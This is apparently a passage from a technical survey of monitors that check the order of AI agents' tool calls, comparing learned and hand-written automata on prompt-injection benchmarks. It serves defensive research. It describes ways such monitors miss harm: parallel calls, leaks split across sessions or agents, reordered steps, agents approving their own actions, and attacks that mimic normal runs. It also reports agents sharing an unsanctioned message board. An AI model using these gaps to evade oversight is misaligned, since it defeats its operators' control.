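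There may be no general way to tell whether an arbitrary regular rule has a regular closure. Jacques Sakarovitch proved that a program can always decide this only if independence is transitive, meaning that whenever x is independent of y and y of a third symbol z, x is also independent of z. The office relation is not transitive, because packaging is independent of deleting and deleting of sending, but packaging has to come before sending. A designer can avoid the problem by using forbidden sequences, or by limiting the counts in rules that need them.

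### Calls that run in parallel

A model can request several tools in one reply, and the application may run them at the same time. Most monitors still receive the calls as a list. In AgentLTL, for example, Elkoussy and Perez give every call a position and define order by position alone.

A tool call's position in the transcript may not match the order in which the calls took effect. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, tested the component that runs tool calls in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. The component starts all the calls of a turn together, and each takes effect when it finishes, but the results go into the transcript in the order of the requests. Khan gave models a five-step job: create a database, update its structure, load data, build a search index and open the service to users. When the last step ran fastest, the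 service opened before the database existed.

| Model | Turns with several calls | Turns with effects out of order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30 of 30 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 of 30 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 60 | 0 |

In all 33 turns with several calls, the transcript listed the calls in the order requested. In 24 of those turns the effects happened in a different order, which a monitor reading the transcript would have missed. Running the calls one at a time removed the problem. Khan simulated the tools and their delays, so the counts don't show how often this happens in practice. But the mechanism is the same for any model that requests several calls at once.

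If the log records when calls finished, a monitor can use those times. Otherwise it can treat the calls of one turn as unordered and assume the worst order. To check for a forbidden sequence, it only has to sort the turn's calls into the order of the pattern before reading them. If the rule is that approval must come before sending, the monitor reads the send calls first. An agent that requests both in one turn then sets off an alarm, which seems fair because nothing guarantees that the approval came first.

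A gate that blocks calls can also let violations through when the agent makes calls in parallel. Suppose each approval permits one send, and the agent requests two sends in the same turn with only one approval. If the gate checks both before either takes effect, it finds the same unused approval each time and releases both. Ferrando's proof that a blocking monitor prevents violations assumes that the checked history is the actual one, with decisions and effects taking place one at a time. For parallel calls, the gate has to check and release each call in a single step that no other call can interrupt.

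Some systems run calls out of order on purpose. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicts a coding agent's next calls and runs them early in isolated copies of its files. It accepts the results in the original order, after checking that they are still valid. This made the agent 1.31 times as fast on 100 programming tasks. A monitor for such a system should read the accepted results, because a log of when calls started would list them in the wrong order and include predicted calls that the system later discarded.

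### Several tasks in one log

An agent may also work on several tasks at once. Suppose that for one task it reads a restricted record and later deletes a log, and for another it packages a brochure and sends it. If it packages and sends the brochure between the read and the deletion, the combined sequence is r p s d. The monitor raises an alarm although neither task contains the forbidden sequence.

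Mixing tasks can also hide a violation when a rule requires one action to happen before another. In Ferrando's test with incident reports, the monitor kept a separate state for each incident. Once Ferrando erased the incident's identifier, the monitor accepted an approval for incident A as authorisation for a report on incident B.

That was the only one of six unsafe requests that the system released. One in six is not an error rate, because the other five were unsafe for reasons that did not involve the identifier, such as a forbidden destination.

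The identifier also has to come from a reliable source. In Ferrando's system, the application attached it before work on an incident began, and every call made during that work inherited it. A claim of approval in the text of a report did not count as evidence. If the model had to fill in the identifier, one mistake could assign an approval to the wrong task.

Keeping a separate state for each task takes little memory. With five tasks open, the office monitor stores five of the states in the table above. If the number of open tasks has no limit, no single finite automaton can follow them all. A lookup table that gains an entry for each new task solves this, but the monitor then needs a rule for when it can remove an entry.

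Some actions affect more than one task. If all tasks share a log, deleting it during one task also removes the traces of the others, so the mapping should pass the deletion symbol d to every open task. Otherwise an agent could leak a record during one task and delete the log during another, and neither task's state would reach the alarm.

### One task in several sessions or agents

A monitor that starts afresh with every session has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a leak split across sessions. If an agent reads and packages a record on Monday, then sends it and deletes the log on Tuesday, Monday's session ends in state {r, p}. Tuesday's monitor starts with no steps matched, so neither s nor d counts. The agent may have stopped for an ordinary reason, such as waiting for a client's address. Saving the state when the session ends and restoring it when the task resumes would catch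 the leak. But a state kept for weeks also accumulates more accidental matches, so the operator has to decide when old steps should expire.

The same problem arises when one agent prepares a file and another sends it. The first agent's monitor matches two of the four steps and the second agent's monitor matches none, although together the agents have completed all four. Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes shared an unsanctioned message board in July 2026. Monitoring each agent separately can miss harm that such agents cause only by acting together.

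A combined log closes the gap if the monitor can put the entries in order. Ferrando's system uses the order in which events reach a central point and does not reconstruct the order across separate machines. Network delays can change the order of arrival, and the clocks of two machines may disagree.

Vector clocks, which Ang and Mathur use to order events in different threads, don't rely on the time of day. Each agent keeps a list with one counter for every agent. It raises its own counter at each call and sends the list with every message. The receiver keeps the larger value of each counter. One call came before another, and could have influenced it, if none of the first call's counters is larger and at least one is smaller. If each call has a larger counter somewhere, their order is unknown and the monitor can treat them as unordered. In the office, the message that hands over the packaged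 file establishes that r and p came before s. The rule doesn't depend on whether the deletion came before or after the sending. The method works only if every channel between the agents carries the lists.

Some harm can occur even when every agent does its own job properly, and it is visible only in the agents' combined log. In an example from Khan, an agent reads a trip's date, 14 June, and begins to draft a flight booking. Meanwhile, the user asks another agent to move the trip to 21 June. The first agent then books a flight for the old date. An automaton for this pattern needs four states: no date read, date current, date out of date, and action taken on an old date. Reading the date again returns the automaton from the third state to the second.

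Such a match does not always affect the model's decision. In a controlled test of 200 cases where a model had used an outdated value, supplying the current one changed its decision in 75%. Khan found no case of the pattern in the recorded multi-agent runs that the software could parse, but most of those runs were conversations between agents, with no shared data to overwrite.

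## Automata learned from recorded runs

The monitors described so far require someone to write down the harmful sequence, or at least the rule it breaks. If an operator has recorded runs of an agent, a program can build the automaton from them instead. It can learn which sequences are normal and treat everything else as suspect, or learn which sequences tend to come before a bad outcome. Learning what is normal requires no examples of attacks, and the resulting monitor may stop a leak that uses a sequence nobody foresaw, but it will also stop harmless work that uses an unfamiliar sequence.

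### System calls in the 1990s

The idea is much older than AI agents. A running program makes system calls to have the operating system open a file, start another program and so on. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, defined a program's normal behaviour by short-range patterns in these calls. In their first experiments, the patterns stayed stable while standard Unix programs ran normally, and the method detected several common intrusions through the programs that handled mail and printing. Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (2008), in *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*, connect this work to immunology, since the body must also defend itself against external and internal threats.

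Someone has to decide which runs count as normal. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) collected normal behaviour both by exercising as many ordinary uses of a program as possible and by recording the program in live use. Operators of AI agents have the same choice. Staged runs may leave out requests that real users make, while live recordings may contain an attack.

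The simplest monitor of this kind stores every sequence of, say, three consecutive calls in normal runs and reports any other sequence. This monitor is already a finite automaton, because its state is the last two calls. Later researchers built more elaborate automata from recorded calls or from a program's code. They also found that attacks resembling normal behaviour could evade these monitors.

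### Praetor's profile of normal runs

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) applies the idea to the tool calls of AI agents. Its system, Praetor, builds an automaton in four steps from harmless runs.

1. Give every recorded call a state, which consists of the tool's name and the names of up to three tools called just before it. The same tool gets different states after different histories.
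2. Record every move from one state to the next, together with the arguments of the call that made the move.
3. Remove any state with fewer than three recorded moves out of it, and repeat until no such state is left. Rare states would give unreliable limits on arguments.
4. Set limits on the arguments for each remaining move. A number may be at most 5% below the lowest recorded value or 5% above the highest. A value from a fixed list must match a recorded one. For free text, a small language model turns each string into 384 numbers, and a new string passes if it is close enough to the average of the recorded ones.

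Taken literally, step 3 would delete far too many states. The state for a run's last call has no move out of it, so it would be deleted first, then the state before it, and so on back to the start. The working system presumably exempts final states, but the published algorithm exempts only the start state.

When the agent proposes a call, Praetor looks up the current state and the tool. If the move exists and the arguments are within the move's limits, Praetor forwards the call. Otherwise it blocks the call, returns an error and stays in the same state. Fifteen tools allow up to 15⁴ = 50,625 states, but Dang's profile of a customer-service agent, built from 500 runs, has only 450.

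Suppose the office agent's harmless runs come in two kinds, each recorded many times. In the first, r p s o, the agent mails a report to a client and then does something routine. In the second, p s d, it mails a brochure and clears an old log. Praetor would then permit the following calls.

| Calls so far | Permitted next |
|---|---|
| none | r or p |
| r | p |
| r p | s |
| r p s | o |
| p | s |
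| p s | d |

This profile blocks the forbidden sequence r p s d at its last call, although it was given no definition of what is forbidden. It also blocks r s d, in which the agent pastes the record into an email. It stops that sequence at s, before anything leaves the office, whereas the hand-written five-state machine allows the leak.

An agent can still leak the record with the reordered sequence r p d s, because Praetor blocks d but stays in the state for r p, where s is permitted. Judged by tool names alone, this last call looks the same as sending the client's report, and only a limit on the recipient could stop it. The profile also blocks an agent that mails a report and then clears an old log, a harmless sequence that is missing from the recordings.

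Each state in the profile also covers only four calls, so a read drops out after four others. Dang tested states with different numbers of earlier calls on the general attacks described below and on a special set in which each attack begins with three harmless steps.

| Earlier calls in the state | Success of general attacks | Success of attacks with a harmless opening | Harmless tasks broken |
|---|---|---|---|
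| 1 | 15% | 100% | not reported |
| 2 | 8.5% | 45% | not reported |
| 3 | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 2.1% | not reported | 3.2% |
| 5 | 2.0% | not reported | 7.1% |

Using five earlier calls instead of three hardly reduces the success of attacks but breaks more than three times as many harmless tasks. A longer history splits the recordings into more states, and more of those states fall below the minimum of three moves. The best history length will differ between agents. The harmless opening in the special attacks is also three calls long, so the column for those attacks is weak evidence about attacks with longer openings.

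### What the Praetor test measured

Dang took the attacks from Agent Security Bench, which covers agents in various jobs, and made 1,000 attempts with each of five kinds, including planted instructions, poisoned tools and multi-step theft of data. In three structured workflows (customer service, database administration and operating-system tasks), 79.0% of attacks succeeded without a monitor. With Aegis, a scanner that checks calls without tracking their order, 12.8% succeeded, and with Praetor, 2.2% did. None of the 3,000 attempts at multi-step theft got past Praetor, while 35% got past Aegis.

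Praetor did worse with agents whose work is less predictable: 8.6% of attacks succeeded against a travel planner and 12.6% against a research agent. The more varied the normal runs are, the more sequences the profile has to permit. Dang does not report how Aegis did with these two agents, so it is unclear whether Praetor keeps its advantage with them.

The normal runs came from a different collection, ToolBench. This is a serious weakness in the test. The two collections differ in their tools and tasks, so a monitor could score very well by blocking every sequence that doesn't occur in ToolBench, without detecting anything harmful. Running the harmless tasks of Agent Security Bench through the same profile would show how much of the result comes from this difference, but Dang measured broken tasks only on ToolBench runs.

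Some attacks failed because they needed a tool that never appears in the normal runs. These attacks account for 42% of the blocked thefts in customer service, 28% in database administration and 15% in the operating-system tasks. A plain list of permitted tools would have stopped them all. Dang credits the remaining blocks to sequence tracking, but some of those sequences may have been unfamiliar only because the two collections arrange their tasks differently. The 42% is also uncertain, because the paper gives read_db as an example of a missing tool but counts three permitted paths in the customer-service profile that end in read_db.

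In an experiment closer to a hard case, Dang attached the endings of 1,000 attacks to the beginnings of normal runs, and only 14 of the results followed a permitted path. The argument limits stopped all 14, but with so few cases, the true share of such attacks that get past the limits could be as high as 23%. The limits on free text are also fairly easy to satisfy. When attackers reworded their arguments, 18% of the attempts passed. Requiring an exact match for sensitive arguments such as file paths cut this to 0.4%, provided someone had listed every sensitive argument.

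Praetor broke two of 100 harmless tasks (2.0%, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 7.0%). It blocked 12 calls in those 100 runs, most without ruining the task, so between 2% and 12% of the runs had a false alarm. With 5,000 recorded runs instead of 500, the share of broken tasks fell to 0.2%, while attack success rose only slightly, to 2.6%. Most false alarms therefore seem to come from having too few recorded runs, which an operator can fix by recording more.

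Changes to the agent are harder to handle. After Dang replaced a fifth of the tools, the old profile broke 24% of harmless tasks. Adding 350 human-approved sequences reduced this to 3.8% and was estimated to take almost nine hours of work.

### One state per action

*Automata from Agent Traces* builds smaller machines from twelve public datasets of 184 to 8,337 runs each, covering coding, browsing, customer service and other work. A program first arranges the runs in a prefix tree, in which runs share a path until they first differ, and then merges states. The 2,000 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent give a tree of 59,510 states, which merging reduces to 25. Across all the datasets, the finished machines have 7 to 43 states.

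In every dataset, the machine has as many states as there are different actions, plus one for the start. Its state therefore depends only on the last action. It accepts a run if the first action and every pair of neighbouring actions occurred somewhere in the recordings. Trained on the two kinds of harmless office run above, it would accept r p s d, because r p and p s occur in one kind and s d in the other. Praetor rejects that sequence because its states also depend on earlier actions.

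The article says its merging rule combines states that permit exactly the same continuations. Such a rule would produce a machine with no loops that accepts only the recorded runs and their beginnings. The published machines have loops and replay new runs almost perfectly, so the actual merging must be much looser. The article also reports that the number of states never changes when different runs go into the training set, and cites this as evidence that the structure belongs to the agent. But a machine with one state per action has the same number of states as long as every action appears in the training set.

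Failed runs fit the machine as well as successful ones do, since they consist of the same familiar pairs. The article uses the AUROC to measure how well a score predicts failure. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The degree of fit alone has an AUROC of about 0.50.

Prediction gets much better when a separate classifier uses statistics collected at each state, including how often the run visits the state, how long the messages are and how many errors occur. The classifier also uses a measure of how surprising the moves are. A move with probability P adds −log₂ P bits of surprise, so one that happens half the time adds 1 bit and one that happens 1% of the time adds about 6.6 bits. Failed runs tend to contain more improbable moves.

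| Dataset | Actions | States | AUROC of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith (coding) | 9 | 10 | 0.70 |
| ATBench (safety) | 14 | 15 | 0.894 |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 24 | 25 | 0.799 |
| AgentNet (desktop) | 24 | 25 | 0.890 |
| WebArena (web) | 24 | 25 | 0.903 |
| τ²-bench telecom (customer service) | 42 | 43 | 0.941 |

The table only weakly supports the article's claim that larger machines predict better. The three machines with 25 states range from 0.799 to 0.903, while the one for ATBench reaches 0.894 with only 15. ATBench is the only one of these datasets with safety labels, and its average over repeated tests with different splits was somewhat lower, at 0.864. This result is promising for detecting danger, but it comes from a classifier that also uses message lengths and errors, which are not part of the automaton.

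Much of the information also becomes available only late in a run. The best single predictor for SWE-agent is whether the run reaches the submission step, which 94.8% of successful runs and 55.7% of failed runs do. A monitor can't use this while the run is still going, so the article also tests a simple live monitor that raises an alarm when a run keeps repeating itself after visiting enough different states. Its AUROC is 0.66 a quarter of the way through a run.

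On SWE-agent, this monitor catches 95.5% of failing runs, and 85.9% of its alarms are correct. These figures are less impressive than they look because about 84% of the runs fail. Out of 1,000 runs, 840 would fail, and the monitor would catch about 802 of them. Since 85.9% of its alarms are correct, it would raise about 934 in total, including about 132 on the 160 successful runs. An operator who stopped every flagged run would lose over 80% of the successful ones.

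The machines reject at least 99.9% of runs whose actions have been shuffled. Long shuffled runs are easy to reject because they have many chances to contain an unfamiliar pair of actions. Even if each pair had an 80% chance of being familiar, only 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%, of runs with 30 pairs would pass. Smaller changes are a better test. The machines reject 77% to 100% of runs with one action replaced, one added or two neighbours swapped.

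This strictness is also a drawback for a safety monitor. If the recordings contain two independent steps in only one order, the automaton will raise a false alarm when an agent takes them in the other order.

### Merging histories by their risk

Huang and colleagues' PrefixGuard learns from both successful and failed runs. A neural network gives each step one of 16 or 32 learned labels, based on the words of its action, tool, arguments and result. A second, recurrent network keeps a running summary of the labels and estimates the risk that the run will end in failure within the next H steps. Training adjusts both networks at once.

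Each recorded run needs only an overall verdict of success or failure. In a failed run, PrefixGuard marks a position as positive if at most H steps remain and as negative otherwise. It marks every position in a successful run as negative. With H = 3, a failed run of 20 steps has four positive positions, after steps 17, 18, 19 and 20.

PrefixGuard then builds a DFA from the labels. It starts with a prefix tree and counts, for each node, the n training runs that reached it and the share r̂ of them that failed within H steps. It may merge two nodes u and v if

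|r̂_u − r̂_v| ≤ √(½ ln(2/η)) × (1/√n_u + 1/√n_v),

with η = 0.05, and if the same holds for the nodes that follow them on every shared label. The square root in front is about 1.36. With 100 runs at each node, the shares may differ by up to 0.27, so nodes with 30% and 50% failures can merge. With 10,000 runs at each, the limit is 0.027 and the same nodes stay apart.

This rule makes sense for common histories but is risky for rare ones. If only four recorded runs began in a certain way and all four failed, their node can still merge with one that 10,000 runs passed through, of which only 31% failed. The rule could easily merge a rare attack into an ordinary state this way. It also doesn't require the merged histories to contain similar actions, as long as their failure rates are close.

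The finished automata have 5 to 32 states on average, depending on the benchmark and on H. They achieve 90.9% of the recurrent network's area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well each ranks risky positions above safe ones. A person can follow a run through an automaton of that size and see where the run left the path of successful runs, which is hard to do with a neural network.

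### Setting the alarm threshold

A risk estimate becomes an alarm only when someone picks a threshold. Huang and colleagues set theirs so that about 10% of successful runs should cause a false alarm. They take n successful runs that played no part in training, note the highest risk in each, and sort these values from low to high. The threshold goes just above the value in position

k = ⌈0.9 × (n + 1)⌉,

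where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For the web benchmark WebArena, n is 136 and k is 124, so at most 12 of the 136 runs lie above the threshold.

The next successful run brings the number to 137. If it comes from the same source as the others, its highest risk is equally likely to take any of the 137 places in the order, so the chance that it exceeds the value in position 124 is at most 13/137, or 9.5%. This limit on false alarms holds for any risk score, however poorly it predicts failure, but it does not guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch.

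The limit also holds only on average over possible sets of calibration runs. The network's actual false-alarm rate ranged from 10.8% to 13.1% across values of H on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare this kind of calibration with a stricter one, which keeps the rate below the limit for all but a small share of calibration sets. The stricter method sets a more cautious threshold and usually needs more data. They found that the quality of the signal limits how well the monitor works with either method. Their monitors caught almost all harmful outputs when the signal came from a model trained on the same dataset, but less than 80% when it came from a general safety classifier.

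At the nominal 10% rate, the recall of PrefixGuard's recurrent network, averaged over different values of H, ranged from 56.1% on WebArena to 93.0% on τ²-bench. Recall here means the share of failed runs with an alarm before the last step. The DFA has its own threshold, set in the same way, and sometimes does much worse than the network, as the results for H = 3 show.

| Benchmark | Network: recall | Network: false alarms | DFA: recall | DFA: false alarms |
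|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 99.7% | 12.3% | 99.6% | 8.7% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 96.4% | 9.5% | 96.3% | 6.4% |
| SkillsBench (mixed tasks) | 74.1% | 9.0% | 38.7% | 4.0% |
| WebArena (web) | 51.4% | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |

On WebArena, the DFA never raised an alarm for any value of H, because it has too few risk levels. Between 15 and 62 of the 136 successful calibration runs passed through its riskiest state, but only 12 runs were allowed above the threshold. The threshold therefore had to be set too high for any state to trigger an alarm. The network doesn't have this problem because almost every run gets a different highest risk. An operator who looked only at the DFA's ranking score would wrongly expect a useful monitor. Splitting the states more finely helps. On SkillsBench, a stricter merging rule reduced the number of machines that never raised an alarm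 from 13 of 24 to one, but the machines grew from roughly a dozen states to between 80 and 167.

A monitor with high recall may still leave little time to act. With H = 3 on τ²-bench, an average of 16.5% of the run remained when the network raised its alarm. On WebArena, where the network missed about half the failures, the average was 3.5%.

Huang and colleagues also trained a network on the average of all the steps so far, which discards their order. The recurrent network beat it in only nine of 24 settings, mostly those with a short H. Knowing what kinds of steps have occurred is often enough to predict failure, but not to check rules about order, such as approval before sending.

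### Failure and danger

PrefixGuard's labels record whether the agent completed its task. If an office agent completes its task of sending a client's report but also leaks a restricted record, the run counts as a success. If many recorded runs were like this, PrefixGuard would learn to treat leaking as a low-risk step. The labels also count harmless runs as failures, such as when an agent gives up because it can't find a file.

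Huang and colleagues give evidence of how far task failure and rule-breaking can diverge. They wrote five rules for the retail tasks of τ²-bench, for example that a refund must go to the original payment method or the customer's own gift card. Of 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successful, 21 (8%) broke at least one rule, as did 19 of 94 failed runs (20%). A failure warning therefore carries some information about misconduct, but a perfect predictor of failure would have missed the 21 successful runs, which were more than half of those that broke a rule.

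A learned machine can be combined with a hand-written rule. The researchers ran one of their DFAs in parallel with a monitor for the rule that an agent must read something between any two changes it makes. In one DFA state, the estimated risk of failure was 13.8%. Adding the rule split this estimate into 9.8% for runs allowed to make another change, 15.8% for those that had to read something first and 30.8% for those that had broken the rule. The combination also raised the ranking score from 0.457 to 0.510. The two seem to complement each other, since the rule defines what is forbidden and the recorded runs show what usually follows.

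### Estimating the probability of harm

*ProbGuard* predicts danger directly. An expert lists statements about the situation, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of true and false statements is a state, and the expert specifies which states are unsafe. The system then learns a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, assuming that this probability depends only on the current state.

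With n_ij recorded moves from state i to state j, n_i moves out of i in total, and k_i moves out of i that the expert considers possible, the estimate is

P(j | i) = (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i).

Adding 1 to each count keeps a possible move from getting probability 0 just because it is missing from the recordings. This changes the estimates a lot when data are scarce. For example, if a state has four possible next states, including the unsafe state, and none of the ten recorded moves out of it went to the unsafe state, the estimated probability of that move is still 1/14, or about 7%.

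The probability h(i) of ever reaching an unsafe state is 1 if i is unsafe. Otherwise it is the average of h over the next states, weighted by their probabilities:

h(i) = Σ_j P(j | i) h(j).

Suppose that after reading a restricted record, the office agent packages it 40% of the time, and that it leaks 10% of the packaged records. In all other cases it finishes safely. The probability of a leak is then 10% after packaging and 0.4 × 10% = 4% after reading. If the operator sets the monitor to step in when the probability of finishing safely drops below 95%, it steps in after packaging but not after reading. A partial-match score does not depend on how common leaks are.

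For rules with a deadline, the system runs the chain together with a countdown automaton, similar to the earlier one for giving notice within k calls, so it can estimate the probability that the countdown will run out.

The tests covered self-driving and household tasks, with 30 recorded runs per scenario or task. The driving software, Apollo, is not a language model, so the driving results show only that the method works on another kind of system. In seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law, the monitor warned every time. False alarms rose with the required probability of staying safe, from 0% of safe drives at 0.3 to 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. The earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but at 0.7, where every safe drive also set off an alarm. At 0.3, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and three of the seven came less than a second ahead.

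The household agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. When the estimated probability of staying safe fell below the threshold, the monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt and let it continue.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
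| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at a threshold of 0.9 nearly eliminates unsafe runs, but 87% of runs then end with neither harm nor a finished task. The warning offers a better tradeoff, with about as many completed tasks as stopping at 0.3 and half as many unsafe runs. However, it works only if the agent follows it, and an agent controlled by a planted instruction may not.

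Thirty runs are too few for the paper's guarantees. According to its analysis, estimating the relevant probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 185 to 1,016 runs in the driving scenarios and 530 to about 100,000 in the household ones, where the guarantee is stronger. The guarantees also assume that the states contain everything relevant about the past. If the office's states recorded only the latest call, sending a restricted record would have the same estimated risk as sending a brochure. Adding the statement "the agent has read a restricted record" fixes that case, but a person has to recognize that it is needed.

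The probabilities also reflect how the agent behaved in the recordings. If those contain no prompt injections, the chain may assign a leak a very low probability right up to the call that sends the record, because an agent following a planted instruction no longer moves between states with the recorded probabilities. Praetor can still block such a call if it is unfamiliar at that point, but an attack that follows a common path would trigger neither system.

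## Detection and false alarms on recorded attacks

A hand-written rule needs no training data, but its author can't know how often it will fire until someone tests it on recorded runs. Kekatos and colleagues tested five general rules on three public collections of runs. They replayed the logs through a monitor without running any agent, so they could test every rule on the same behaviour.

### Three collections of runs

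Most of the runs come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four workplaces: a bank, a travel agency, a team that uses Slack, and an office with email, calendar and files. It has 97 ordinary user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same workplace gives 629 test cases. In each case, text planted in an email, web page or file tells the agent to pursue the attacker's goal. A program then checks the state of the workplace to see whether the attack succeeded. A language model doing this check might also be fooled by the planted text.

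The main replay used 6,680 attacked runs of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 123 runs without an attack. The attack succeeded in 1,931 (28.9%) of the attacked runs. Each test case appears more than ten times on average, with different wordings of the planted text, so there are fewer independent tests than runs. *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a later version of AgentDojo from the US government's AI Safety Institute, fixes some bugs and drops some low-quality tasks.

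Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 plan each of STAC's 483 attack chains as two to six tool calls. The model then tried each call in a simulated environment and revised those that failed, so the finished chains work in practice. STAC has no harmless runs, so it can be used to measure recall but not false alarms. Li and colleagues did not test their attacks against monitors that look for patterns of actions, which the replay partly does.

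The records in *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) are shorter and more varied. There are 569 of them, averaging 2.6 rounds of action and result, and people labeled each one safe or unsafe. In some unsafe records, the agent follows a planted instruction. In others, it makes a mistake, such as switching off the security cameras along with everything else when the user leaves home. In the safe records, the agent could have caused harm but didn't, so they are a harder test than records of random office work. The copy that Kekatos and colleagues replayed has 571 records, 301 unsafe and 270 safe.

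### Five rules and a three-state machine

There are five rules, one for each keyword class described earlier, from destructive actions to device control. Each rule requires a risky action to have an approval earlier in the run.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote the rules in metric first-order temporal logic. "First-order" means a rule can contain variables for values in the trace, as in "for every payee p", and "metric" means it can limit the time between events. They used MonPoly, an existing monitor for this logic. Unlike a finite automaton, MonPoly can store any number of payees.

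The five general rules don't use this power. Their only variable identifies the run, so within one run each rule is the earlier φ₂, "no sending before an approval", with a risky action instead of sending. A machine with the states "waiting", "approved" and "violated" can check each rule.

On AgentDojo, the monitor needs only two states because none of the recorded runs contains an approval. The user writes one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so nobody can approve anything. The monitor raises an alarm at the first risky call, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would give the same verdicts. Their AgentDojo results therefore measure how well risky tool names indicate an attack, and provide almost no evidence about the value of tracking order.

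Approvals are common in some other logs. Kekatos and colleagues checked 1,980 runs of τ-bench, where the customer-service agent must ask before it changes anything, and found that the user gave permission before the change in 52.5% of them. In STAC, the user gave permission before the harmful step in only 0.6% of the chains. However, τ-bench has no attacks, so nobody can measure recall on it.

An approval in the log may also be worthless because the agent can make the approving call itself, as it did in the STAC chain described earlier that ends with confirm_for_deletion and delete. The monitor missed that attack.

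### What the rules caught

| Collection | Harmful runs with an alarm | Harmless runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | no harmless runs |
| AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

For STAC, the table counts alarms at the final, harmful call. Kekatos and colleagues checked this result with four monitors, including a version of MonPoly with a machine-checked proof and the independently written DejaVu. All four flagged the same 347 chains. Their agreement makes a programming error in the monitor unlikely, but all four received the same symbols, so any mistake in the symbols would affect them all. Most of the missed chains ended in an action that none of the five classes covers, such as editing a spam rule, changing a calendar entry or adding text to an existing file.

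The rules barely work on R-Judge, where they fire on unsafe records only about 1.4 times as often as on safe ones. Many records are unsafe because of what the agent wrote, such as bad advice or someone's private details, and tool names don't show what the agent wrote.

A monitor that reads the text can catch far more unsafe records, though it may also raise more false alarms. Yuan and colleagues asked language models to judge the records, and GPT-4o did best. Among the records with planted instructions, it caught 91.5% of the unsafe ones but flagged 58% of the safe ones. Among the records without an attacker, it caught 72% of the unsafe ones and flagged 11% of the safe ones.

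### When sending mail is both the attack and the job

The AgentDojo average combines four very different workplaces.

| Workplace | Successful attacks with an alarm | Harmless runs with an alarm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 19 of 24 (79.2%) | 1.2 |
| Slack | 63.9% | 4 of 26 (15.4%) | 4.2 |
| Travel | 16.5% | 3 of 27 (11.1%) | 1.5 |
| Office | 62.9% | 10 of 46 (21.7%) | 2.9 |

The last column is recall divided by the benign firing rate. An alarm multiplies the odds that a run is harmful by this number. In banking, the rules catch nearly every successful attack, but an alarm raises the odds by only a fifth, because a banking agent moves money whether or not an attacker has hijacked it. The travel agency's agent seldom moves money or sends data out, so the rules rarely fire on either harmful or benign runs.

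Debenedetti and colleagues ran into the same problem with a different defence, in which the agent chose the tools it needed before reading any untrusted data and all other tools were then blocked. This cut the success rate of attacks to 7.5%, but in 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task are also sufficient for the attack. In those cases, a monitor that checks only which tools an agent used cannot reliably distinguish the attack from the task. Rules about the payee or the recipient can do so in some of them.

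More accurate tool labels don't solve this. When Kekatos and colleagues replaced the keyword classes of the 54 tools from the earlier typing test with hand-assigned ones, recall on AgentDojo rose from 70.1% to 79.9%, but the benign firing rate rose from 29.3% to 43.9%. The ratio of recall to benign firing rate fell from 2.4 to 1.8, so an alarm became less informative. Some of the keyword errors had evidently been preventing false alarms. A more cautious version, which ignored every tool with more than one risk class, had slightly lower AgentDojo rates than the keyword version, with 69.0% recall and 26.0% benign firing, but it reduced recall on STAC from 71.8% to 61.7%.

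### How harmless the harmless runs were

The 123 runs without an attack probably include some in which the agent was given an attacker's goal directly, as if the user had asked for it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo does this with each attacker goal to check that it is achievable. Kekatos and colleagues seem to have counted these runs as harmless. They report 46 harmless runs for the office environment, which has 40 user tasks and six attacker goals. The sums also match for Slack and travel, and for banking after adding back the one run they excluded for having no tool calls.

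If so, about 27 of the harmless runs carry out requests such as sending as much money as possible to a particular account. An alarm on such a run is technically false, since the user asked for it, but few real users make such requests. The published counts don't show which runs caused the alarms, so the rules fired on somewhere from about 15% to 34% of the ordinary tasks, depending on how many of the 36 alarms were on runs that carry out attacker goals.

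The failed attacks provide another estimate of the benign firing rate. The rules fired on 938 of these 4,749 runs, or about 20%. In many of the failed attacks the agent presumably did only what the user wanted, although in others it may have started on the attacker's goal or given up early. A rate near 20% would be better than the reported 29.3%, but still far too high for a monitor that blocks calls.

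### How many calls remain after the alarm

A warning, including one from a partial-match score, can prevent harm only if it comes before the harmful call. Kekatos and colleagues measured when the first alarm came.

| First alarm | AgentDojo, successful attacks | STAC chains |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final harmful call | 1,012 (52.4%) | 57 (11.8%) |
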